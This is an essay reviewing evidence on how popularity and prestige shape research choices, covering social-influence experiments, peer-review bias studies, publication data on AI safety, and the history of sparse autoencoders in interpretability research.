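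In the urn experiments, there is a right answer and the participants who guess earlier have no reputation. Experiments on popularity can show how much a crowd's favourite depends on chance, but they usually involve matters of taste, so they cannot show that copying was a mistake.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment on a website called Music Lab. Its 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site popular with teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the download counts started at zero, so each world was a separate run from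 the same starting point.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the group without counts. The hits also differed from world to world. Salganik and colleagues treated a song's popularity in the group without counts as a measure of its quality. By that measure, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, participants who saw the download counts also saw the songs ranked by downloads, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. Ranking also moved the hits to the top of the page, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from the stronger evidence of popularity. Position may have mattered a lot, because they report that the median participant listened to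 one song and downloaded none.

In *Leading the Herd astray* (2008), a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the true popularity of the songs, so that the least popular ones appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

Downloading a free song takes almost no time or effort, so these experiments provide little evidence about how a researcher would choose to spend a year. They show why popularity can be misleading in hindsight. A person who had seen only one of the eight worlds could easily have concluded that its hits were bound to succeed. A research field also has only one history, so someone who remembers that a method was the obvious choice in 2023 cannot find out how obvious it would have looked if a different laboratory had published first.

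### Building on popular work

The Music Lab's listeners only chose among existing songs, but researchers also produce the ideas that others choose from. Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, studied both choosing and producing with 1,008 people and small black-and-white images. Each participant saw up to 12 recent images, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels and added the result to the collection. They tried to make an image that later participants would pick. In half of the 128 collections, participants could see how often earlier participants had picked each image.

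Visible counts made the collections less diverse and made them move away from the starting image more slowly. People who saw the counts built on popular images more often and made less ambitious changes. The odds that an edit turned an image into something fundamentally different were 16% lower, while the odds that it extended an existing pattern were 18% higher. Very few people sought out unpopular images, although Gautheron and colleagues had expected some to do so, since these images faced less competition.

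Other people then rated the images. In the first 48 of 60 rounds, images from collections with visible counts scored lower for aesthetics and creativity. The gap narrowed or reversed in the last 12 rounds, although the apparent reversal could easily have been chance. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that large changes help while the images are still poor, but later tend to spoil good ones. If so, copying does the most harm early in a field's development, when there is most to gain from trying something different. Early adopters of an alignment method are usually in that position, though drawing pixel images is only loosely comparable to doing research.

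### AI agents choosing papers to read

Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, applied the Music Lab design to research papers. The subjects were AI agents, each a fresh copy of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no memory of earlier runs. The agents received the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and could choose any number of them to read in full.

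Chupilkin ran ten communities of 100 agents, who chose one after another. In five communities, each agent also saw how many earlier agents in that community had chosen each paper.

| Outcome | No counts | Visible counts |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Different papers chosen in one community, on average | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Different papers chosen across all five communities | 90 | 73 |
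| Papers that made up 80% of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |

The counts narrowed the agents' attention but didn't change their favourites much. The rankings of the papers with and without counts had a correlation of 0.95. But chance differences in the early choices affected later choices more when the counts were visible. If the first ten agents chose a paper 10 percentage points more often than expected, later agents in the same community chose it about 3 points more often with counts and 0.2 points more often without them.

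That pattern is only a correlation, so Chupilkin ran a second experiment with 20 communities of ten agents. It used 20 papers that had been moderately popular among agents who saw no counts. In each community, ten papers chosen at random started with five fabricated selections, and the other ten started with none. A partner community swapped the two groups. Agents chose a paper 60% of the time when it had the head start and 14.45% of the time when it did not.

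This is strong evidence that arbitrary popularity can redirect these agents, but part of the 45-point gap probably arose because papers without a head start lost selections to the ten that had one. The display was also unusually stark, since the first agent in each community saw five selections beside ten papers and none beside the other 104, including papers that agents normally liked best.

We cannot tell from these results how strongly human economists would react to the counts. All the agents came from one model, so they shared its preferences and errors. They also never had to spend time reading the papers they chose. There was no sign that the counts led them to more useful work. The correlation between their choices and the papers' real citations was 0.29 without counts and 0.24 with them, although citations are a poor measure of quality for papers this new. The experiment matters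 most for researchers who use AI agents to search the literature. If those agents can see download or citation counts, the reading lists they produce may repeat the field's existing preferences.

### Famous names in peer review

A download count shows that many people chose something, but prestige can give a person's work extra weight before anyone else has chosen it. Peer review is a good place to test the effect of prestige, because an experimenter can change the name on a paper without changing the text.

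In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked researchers to review a real economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, a former student of Smith's with 42. As *Pandora's Box* recounts, they invited 3,300 researchers. The researchers accepted 38.5% of the invitations that named only Smith, 28.5% of those that named only Inoua and 30.7% of those that named neither.

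People who agree to review a laureate's work may differ from people who agree to review a novice's. Huber and colleagues therefore took the reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author, and randomly gave each of them one of the three versions of the paper. Of those who saw Inoua's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's.

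The text was identical, so the name caused the difference. The reviewers could still have been rational, because a reviewer who cannot check every step may reasonably think that a laureate is less likely to have made a serious mistake. The experiment used only one paper, and nobody knows its true merit, so the results cannot show how much weight the name deserved.

A researcher may defend a bet by saying that the laboratory was respected and its paper was convincing. If the laboratory's name made the paper seem more convincing, the researcher has counted its reputation twice. They could have guarded against this by asking whether the same paper from an unknown group would have persuaded them to spend a year on the method.

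Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer Bias in Single- Versus Double-Blind Peer Review*, ran an experiment at a computer science conference, Web Search and Data Mining 2017. Two reviewers of each paper could see who had written it (single-blind review), and two could not (double-blind). Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. For these reviewers, a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. Multiplying the odds by 2.10 would raise a 20% chance of a favourable recommendation to about 34%.

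*The role of author identities in peer review* (2023) calls this perhaps the best-known experiment of its kind in computer science, but cites published concerns about its design and statistical methods. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, a systematic review, adds that Tomkins and colleagues did not say whether or how they told reviewers about the change in procedure. Reviewers who suspected they were in an experiment might have behaved differently.

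*The present and future of peer review* (2025) cites similar evidence from a comparison of reviews for a medical conference, where reviewers who could see names favoured authors from prestigious institutions in the United States and other English-speaking countries. Randomised trials remain scarce, however. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* (2022) explains that controlled comparisons are difficult because authors usually cannot submit one paper to two venues at once, and that existing studies sometimes reach incompatible conclusions.

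### A null result on herding among reviewers

Reviewers of the same paper often discuss it before the conference decides whether to accept it. If they herd, the first person to speak could determine the outcome. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tested this at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020).

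The organisers chose borderline papers on which the reviewers disagreed, since influence should matter most there, and divided them at random into two groups. For one group, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and then asked the most negative reviewer to contribute. For the other, they reversed the order. They needed to ask both reviewers because asking only the most positive one might have drawn that person into a discussion they would otherwise have skipped, and the paper could have gained an extra supporter without any herding. Many reviewers do skip discussions. At another leading conference in 2016, reviewers posted a message for only 30% of the papers they had reviewed.

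If reviewers herded behind the first speaker, the conference should have accepted more papers from the group in which the positive reviewer opened the discussion. Stelmakh and colleagues found no evidence of this.

The result is reassuring about one kind of influence. Every reviewer had read the paper and submitted a written opinion before the discussion, which may have protected them. The trial did not include reviewers who had yet to form an opinion, so we cannot tell whether writing first made the difference. It also did not test whether a famous reviewer has more influence than an unknown one. A newcomer who has no view of a method and hears about it from its most prominent supporter is in a different position from these reviewers.

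Agreement after a discussion is also weak evidence that a group has found the right answer. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. After discussion, the two members of each pair agreed more with each other, but different pairs agreed no more than before. If the discussions had been steering people towards the truth, the pairs should have converged as well.

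### From a short judgement to a year of work

None of these experimenters randomly varied prestige to see how it affects which research agenda people commit to for a year. Most of their participants made a quick choice with little to lose, and even a careful review takes far less time than a research project. Higher stakes might lead people to check more, but there is little evidence that higher stakes would make them better at weighing other people's findings. When Conlon and colleagues doubled the payments in their online experiment, participants discounted their partner's draws as much as before.

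Choosing a year's work also involves considerations that the urn game leaves out. A newcomer who follows a prestigious laboratory may gain a supervisor or a better chance of a job. An experiment that measured only which project people chose could not show whether they chose it for such benefits or out of misplaced trust in the laboratory's judgement.

A mentoring programme could run a better test by offering newcomers a set of project descriptions and attaching a famous laboratory's name to a random half of them. All the projects would come with the same guaranteed supervision and funding. The newcomers would estimate each project's chance of success before choosing one. After a two-week trial, they would revise their estimates and could switch projects. If the name raised the first estimates and the difference vanished after the trial, prestige would have mattered mainly as a substitute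 for evidence that was easy to obtain. If the difference persisted when the trials went badly, the newcomers would be deferring to the laboratory against their own evidence.

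## What publication and collaboration data show

Publication records show researchers committing months or years to a topic, which short experiments leave out. But outside an experiment, nobody assigns prestige at random. A respected laboratory may attract followers because of its name or because its work is better, and the number of papers that follow could be the same either way. A few studies of science in general have found ways to separate these causes, but the data on AI safety are newer and mostly don't allow this.

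### Ideas that move with people

A method can spread from a prestigious university even if nobody elsewhere cares about the prestige, because graduates take jobs at other universities and bring the method with them. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, looked for this effect in the careers of 5,032 academics at all 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award PhDs. Just 18 of these departments had trained half of the academics.

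Morgan and colleagues also had publication lists for 2,583 of the academics. They searched the titles for five topics, including quantum computing and deep learning, and worked out how each topic first reached each department. New hires brought the topic in 88 of 241 cases (37%), and 81% of those hires had moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. One would expect most moves to go in that direction, since only 12% of the academics worked somewhere more prestigious than where they trained.

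Some hires would appear to bring a topic to a department by coincidence, so Morgan and colleagues shuffled the titles among the papers to estimate how often. For four of the topics, hiring accounted for more arrivals than chance would predict. The largest gap was for mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, where new hires brought the topic to 48% of the departments that adopted it, compared with 21% in the shuffled data. For deep learning, the figures were 35% and 34%. The data may have missed some hires, or deep learning may have been so popular that it reached most departments by other routes.

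They then simulated ideas spreading along the hiring links. Each idea had a fixed chance of passing from one department to the next, which represented its quality. Ideas from prestigious departments travelled further, and weak ideas gained the most from a prestigious origin. Prestige did not affect whether a simulated department adopted an idea, so this advantage came entirely from having more graduates in more places. The simulation also assumed that prestigious departments have no better ideas than others. If they do, the real pattern reflects both the quality of their ideas and their position in the hiring network.

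An AI laboratory whose former staff and students lead groups elsewhere could have the same advantage. Those people may know the method well and have private information about it, so they are not necessarily deferring to the laboratory when they continue to use it.

### What a prestigious appointment adds

Studying work that was finished before its author became prestigious can isolate the effect of the author's name. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) does this for biomedical scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research funder, appointed as investigators. The title refers to the "Matthew effect", the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the extra recognition that well-known scientists receive for work of the same quality.

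The appointment brings money as well as status, and money can improve later research, so Azoulay and colleagues counted citations only to articles that the scientists had published before their appointment. They tried to match each article with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but had not been appointed. The two articles had to be from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and almost the same number of citations up to the appointment. They found a match for 3,636 of the 7,469 articles.

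Ten years after the appointment, the investigators' articles had an average of 60.8 citations and their twins had 56.1, a difference of about 8%. MIT News, reporting on the published version of the study, puts the overall increase at 12%. Nearly all of the effect was on recent work. Articles published the year before the appointment gained about 24 extra citations over ten years, compared with a typical twin's total of 68. Articles published two or more years before the appointment gained little or nothing.

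Status also mattered more when an article's quality was harder to judge. Among the articles from the year before, those in less prominent journals gained about 2.6 extra citations a year, compared with 1.3 in more prominent ones. Articles on newer subjects gained about 2.3, and those on older subjects gained 0.8, which could have been chance.

A new alignment method resembles the articles that gained the most citations, because it is recent and its quality is hard to judge. The effect of the appointment may also understate how much a famous name can matter, since the scientists and their comparison group were all successful already. But adding a citation takes little effort, and the extra citations to these scientists' work do not show that anyone changed what they worked on.

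Azoulay and colleagues also show how much a looser comparison can exaggerate an effect. When they compared articles written after the appointment and matched the scientists but not the journals, the investigators had a much larger lead. Matching the journals too reduced that lead by more than a third. A claim that researchers follow a laboratory because of its prestige should likewise account for the quality of the laboratory's papers.

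### Papers that prominent accounts share

In machine learning, a paper's audience may depend on who shares it online. *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) studied two Twitter accounts, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that regularly post other people's new papers. It matched each shared paper with an unshared one on nine characteristics, including the year, the venue, the topic and the authors' past citations. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

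The two accounts may simply be good at picking papers. To check this, Weissburg and colleagues compared conference review scores for 939 of the pairs and found no significant difference. They also used the scores to adjust for hidden differences between the papers, assuming that a tweet cannot affect a review. Before this adjustment, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more-cited half and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The adjustment reduced these estimates, but not to zero.

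However, review scores are an incomplete check. Reviewers assess whether a paper is sound and new, but an experienced curator may notice that a method is easy to use or that many people are waiting for it, and such a paper would gain citations even without the curator's tweet.

Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) removed this problem in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* by choosing papers at random. They were eleven life scientists, most with more than 10,000 followers. Each month, each scientist tweeted one of five recent articles from a journal in their field, giving 110 tweeted articles and 440 others. On the day of the tweet, people downloaded the tweeted articles 3.9 times as often as the others. After three years, the tweeted articles had 7% or 12% more citations, depending on the database, and either gap could have been due to chance.

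The experiment would very probably have detected an effect of tweets on citations in these fields if it were close in size to the gap for AK's papers. Machine learning researchers may rely on Twitter more than marine biologists do, so the two results could both be right. But the experiment makes it more likely that much of the gap in machine learning comes from the choice of papers.

### AI safety papers at large conferences

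In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine learning conferences. Using only titles and abstracts, the model identified 2,328 as AI safety papers.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
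| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. In 2023 it overtook adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model.

The researchers also searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a match in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. Most of the recent growth therefore came from people outside the organisations on the list.

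These newcomers may still have followed the organisations' lead. The search could detect a job, fellowship or grant, but not a laboratory's influence on a PhD student who read its paper and adopted its method. The researchers also estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations.

The leading laboratories' apparent size depends on how papers are counted. MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Google DeepMind's staff therefore contributed to about 65 papers that others led. The counting rules inflated Mila's total and favoured MATS, which could count as the lead organisation even if it appeared only in a paper's acknowledgements, while a company had to supply the lead authors.

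Conference papers are a partial record of this field. Only nine of the 2,328 papers were about AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it works against its developers. Much safety research appears only as preprints, reports or blog posts, so a laboratory could have considerable influence that these counts do not include.

### Who writes papers with whom

*What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 study by social science PhD students, examined co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities ranked well above them in centrality, a measure of how strongly an institution is linked to other well-connected ones.

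A paper whose authors all work at one company creates no link to another institution, so a laboratory can publish a lot and still be at the edge of a collaboration network. The people who connected the network had often changed employers. Authors with more than one affiliation were less than 10% of all authors, but over 60% of the quarter who most often linked other authors. Most of them had moved in mid-career.

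Commenters on the study objected that 200 papers was too few, because MATS alone had contributed to about 185. They also pointed out that fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. The students acknowledged that fellows might list their universities as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are. They had chosen the papers by hand to represent what people in the field consider its canon, and planned to repeat the analysis with a larger set.

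A larger dataset would give a better map of collaboration, but it still might not measure influence. The students say they chose co-authorship because they were studying collaboration rather than influence. If someone spent a year working on a laboratory's method without meeting its staff, the co-authorship data would show no link between that person and the laboratory.

### How laboratories' priorities reach outsiders

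Reporting and interviews give a better idea of how this influence works, but not of how strong it is. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes a field that trains and funds its own researchers and often publishes without peer review. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, so many researchers use preprint servers or the forum LessWrong instead. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, says people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. A laboratory can therefore attract followers before peer reviewers have assessed its work.

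Fellowships bring newcomers into closer contact with the laboratories. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. A fellow needs a mentor, and mentors from the laboratories will naturally offer projects close to their own work. The fellow may then publish with a university affiliation, so the paper looks like evidence of independent interest in the topic.

Funding is concentrated too. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference papers, while no other philanthropic funder appears in more than ten. Coefficient Giving has given over $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. If a few grantmakers admire the same laboratory, researchers may move towards its methods to get funding, whatever they think of the laboratory.

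Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. This critic's explanation combines a laboratory's prestige with access to money. Transformer also quotes a 2024 paper by the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who joke about why academics joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Other language researchers complain that the newcomers rediscover existing methods. If they are right, some newcomers are reading the laboratories' papers without checking what else is available.

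Outsiders also see only part of what a laboratory knows. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed research before publication, mostly for how it would look, and that this affected which projects people started. A company's published agenda therefore reflects both what its researchers think is promising and what they expect to be allowed to publish. Outside researchers who treat it all as the company's scientific judgement give it too much weight.

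### Counts of interpretability papers

The available counts show that interpretability research grew quickly, though they cover different sets of publications. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, a database of publications, returned 3 items from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from papers at five large AI conferences and found 13 papers on the topic in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

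Other topics grew as fast as mechanistic interpretability. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of papers on it multiplied by 3.7, compared with 4.6 for reasoning and 3.9 for flow matching, a way of generating images and other data. Khanbayov and Kurban list these topics because they grew quickly, so the three are not typical. Of 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022, 30 had at least tripled their annual count by 2025. Interpretability's growth was unusual but far from unique, and a famous safety laboratory is not needed to explain growth of that size.

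Khanbayov and Kurban also tested an early-warning rule based on how recently a topic appeared, how fast it was growing and how widely it had spread. Of the 71 topics that the rule picked out in 2022, only 19 later tripled. They nevertheless suggest that researchers use such signs to choose a direction. Researchers who did so would be herding deliberately, favouring topics likely to become popular whether or not the methods work.

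The best count of sparse autoencoder studies comes from Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026). Their survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, covers 138 studies: 1 from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. They warn against reading these figures as a growth curve, because they selected the studies for a survey, searched mainly from 2024 onwards, and dated each study by its latest version. For example, a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts towards 2025.

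Even with those limits, the figures do not match agarriga's recollection that excitement peaked in 2024 and people later said the method did not work. Google DeepMind's team had also moved most of its effort elsewhere by March 2025. Delay may partly explain the mismatch, since a 2026 paper can report work that began much earlier. The method was also moving into new areas. Studies of speech and of models that combine text with images or sound rose from 1 in 2025 to 11 in 2026, while all other studies rose only from 52 to 55. A researcher who tries an old method on a new kind of data may have their own good reason or be a late follower from a neighbouring field.

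### Four explanations for one surge

Suppose a famous laboratory publishes a method and fifty groups use it within a year. They may be copying the laboratory because they trust its name, or they may have read the paper and found its results convincing. Free software may have made the method easy to try, or funders and mentors may have started to support it. Any of these would lead to a rise in papers soon after the famous one.

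These causes can occur together, as they did with sparse autoencoders. By October 2023, Neel Nanda had published an open-source replication of Anthropic's early work on them, and in March 2024 developers announced two public tools for studying the features they find. Newcomers in 2024 therefore had a famous example, published evidence and ready-made software, and many could also find a mentor on the topic.

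To separate the explanations, analysts would need comparisons in which one cause changes and the others stay nearly the same.

| Explanation | Useful comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a name | Similar methods from a famous group and an unknown one, published at about the same time | More people adopt the famous group's method, though experts who cannot see the names rate both papers equally |
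| Shared evidence | The months before and after an independent test of the method | Adoption rises after a good result and falls after a bad one, whoever ran the test |
| Free tools | Methods whose developers released the software long after the paper | Adoption rises with the software |
| Funding and mentors | Applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant or fellowship | Only the successful applicants take up the topic |

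The test Azoulay and colleagues used could also work here. One could track the methods a researcher published before joining a leading laboratory and compare their uptake with that of similar methods by people who did not move. If more groups began to use the researcher's earlier methods after the move, with no new results or software, the laboratory's name would be the likely cause.

Reactions to a negative result are harder to interpret when a famous team publishes it. The March 2025 report contained evidence against sparse autoencoders and also announced that a famous team was moving away from them. A researcher who then dropped the method might have been persuaded by the evidence or copied the team. Reactions to a negative result from an unknown group would be more informative, since people would probably be responding to the evidence.

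Analysts would also need records of unpublished work. If sixty groups publish on a method, they may be the only groups that tried it, or they may be what remains of 150 after ninety got poor results and stopped. In the second case, the sixty are the groups whose early results were good enough for them to continue. Mentoring programmes could collect this information by recording what each fellow planned to study, why they chose it, what they tried first and when they changed direction.

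Several causes can lead one person to use a method, and they can reinforce one another. For example, a laboratory's reputation can attract the funding that pays for free tools. Even if a good study found that prestige alone had drawn in 30% of a method's users, it could not identify which users they were.

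## Sparse autoencoders: what was known and when

Dated papers and posts can show what a researcher could have read when choosing a method, even though publication counts cannot show what the researcher knew. Sparse autoencoders are a good case to examine because their supporters and critics argued in public almost from the start.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

After each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers, its activation, for each word or part of a word. Researchers once hoped that each number would stand for one concept, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. An activation x is then a sum:

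x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is a concept's direction, and each a is how strongly that concept is present. Most of the a's are zero for any given word, because most concepts have nothing to do with it.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. The standard form, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues set it out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), has an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

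z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction. The list z is typically 16 to 64 times as long as x. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. If λ is 0.1, a reconstruction with an error of 1 and a total feature strength of 40 has a loss of 5. A rougher one with an error of 2 and a total strength of 10 has a loss of 3, so training pushes the autoencoder toward it. Many later designs replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active at once.

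Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without labelling any concepts, then read the passages that activate a feature to work out what it might represent. For a linear probe, they choose a concept first, collect labelled examples of it and fit a direction to them. An autoencoder could therefore reveal a concept that nobody had thought to label. If it did this reliably, researchers could read a model's internal state as a list of named concepts, which would make most other interpretability work easier.

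The method's weak point is that researchers used sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability, because no equation defines "interpretable". In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda explained how sparser features can be less interpretable. The word "elephant" refers to an animal and also begins with E. Suppose a model represents each of these facts as a direction of length 1, and the two directions are at right angles. Using two features at strength 1 gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. One feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activation at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an "elephant" feature that also carries the first letter, and leaves the other feature meaning "begins with E but is not 'elephant'". Researchers call this feature absorption. A later design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reduced it.

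### Two small demonstrations in 2023

Neuroscientists used sparse autoencoders long before interpretability researchers did. The method became popular after two groups published results at about the same time in 2023. One was Hoagy Cunningham and co-authors at MATS, supervised by the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey, and the other was Trenton Bricken and co-authors at Anthropic.

Bricken's team studied a one-layer language model and found features they had not expected. For example, they found three separate features for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. One of the three picked out strings that encoded ordinary text. In November 2023, Scott Alexander explained the work to a general audience on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

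A careful reader in late 2023 had good reason to be interested. Two groups had obtained similar results, which is better evidence than two endorsements of the same paper. However, both relied on the superposition hypothesis, so an error in it could have affected both results. Nanda had also reproduced Anthropic's early work by October. But the model Bricken et al. studied was tiny, and a feature that people can interpret is not necessarily useful.

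Simple alternatives to sparse autoencoders were available by 2023. In a comment on the Google DeepMind report of March 2025, a researcher recalled testing several of them at MATS that year. Linear probes were very good at classification. Subtracting the average activation for one class of examples from the average for another gave a direction that worked well for both classifying text and steering a model. The researcher's team did not compare these methods with sparse autoencoders, which were only just appearing, and published the results as a single figure in a longer paper. In hindsight, the researcher thought the results should have received more attention.

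### The scaling paper and the Golden Gate Bridge

The obvious doubt about sparse autoencoders was whether they would work on a large model. On 21 May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (posted again as a preprint in 2026). The team had trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found abstract features that responded to the same idea in different languages and in images. This was important evidence that few people outside the large companies could have produced.

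Anthropic then reached many more people by letting the public talk to a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about AI, asked it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". A recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels turned into instructions for coating a bridge. Anthropic withdrew the model after about 24 hours.

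Nanda told 80,000 Hours that very few of the people excited by this demonstration asked whether a prompt could have done the same. Nanda suspects that a prompt could not quite have matched it. But the public saw only one feature, so it could not tell whether the same technique would have worked with the Statue of Liberty.

Specialists were more guarded. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (Aizi, 2024), posted on 3 June, Robert Aizi praised the result but worried that naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly might not fit its weaker activations. Smith and colleagues later listed weaker activations among the parts of an autoencoder's output that often make no sense. In July, Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability team, published a list called "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), so the method's originators were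 not presenting the problem as solved.

### Ten predictions and a missing comparison

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, who had written a series of critical posts on interpretability, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper. Casper graded the paper the day it appeared, in *EIS XIII* (2024), posted under the name scasper. The full list of predictions survives on the prediction market site Manifold, in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

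| Prediction | Probability | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| People judge whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers change the model's behaviour with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example shows a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the autoencoder beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| The autoencoder suppresses abilities absent from its training data | 20% | No |
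| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the training data | 25% | No |
| Researchers find and fix a new fault that was not in the training data | 5% | No |
| Reconstruction error reveals abnormal inputs | 15% | No |
| Researchers train the model against disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| Researchers make edits that they did not choose to suit the method | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each prediction that came true, where p is the prediction's probability, and −p for each that did not. The total is the number that came true (3) minus the number expected (3.74), or −0.74.

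This small shortfall in the score is weak evidence that the paper disappointed. If the predictions were independent, Casper's probabilities implied a one-in-three chance that none of the last seven would happen. Some were also unlikely only because Anthropic might not have tried them.

The difference between the first three predictions and the rest is more important, because earlier papers had already done what the first three described, and none of those three results could show that an autoencoder was better than the alternatives. Researchers already had many other ways to change a model's behaviour, and Casper objected that Anthropic had not compared its edits with any of them. Casper also accused the company of overselling its results and omitting earlier work on how interpretability methods can mislead. Casper still called the experiments brilliant in the post, and cited work by Sam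 Marks and co-authors as a sign that autoencoders might help with tasks chosen in advance.

Commenters made some fair replies. One pointed out that outsiders could run many of the missing experiments, but not the scaling experiment. Another asked whether steering a model already counted as a practical task. Casper accepted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because training an autoencoder takes a lot of computing power up front, but thought the comparison was still needed.

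LessWrong's moderators featured the post that raised this objection, and Nanda commented on it. Anyone who followed the field's main forum could have known by the end of May 2024 that the method lacked a good practical comparison with alternatives.

A year later, the market on whether researchers had achieved at least eight of the ten items closed with the answer "no". This is only a rough check, since the market's creator presumed that they had not and invited objections. Critics received some vindication in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a turn towards more practical work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team thanked Casper, Marks, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and others for making its points earlier, and Rohin Shah, a colleague at Google DeepMind, for being right about many of them "well before we were". The thanks covered the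 whole argument for practical testing, not only the criticism of autoencoders, but they show that people inside and outside the company already held similar views.

### An expensive gift to the field

On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the project used about 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Anthropic and OpenAI had spent even more on some of their own work.

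The release was itself a large bet, and it also made independent tests much easier. Outsiders who wanted to test good autoencoders on a capable model had usually needed to train them first. Now they could download them, fit a linear probe to the same activations and compare the two.

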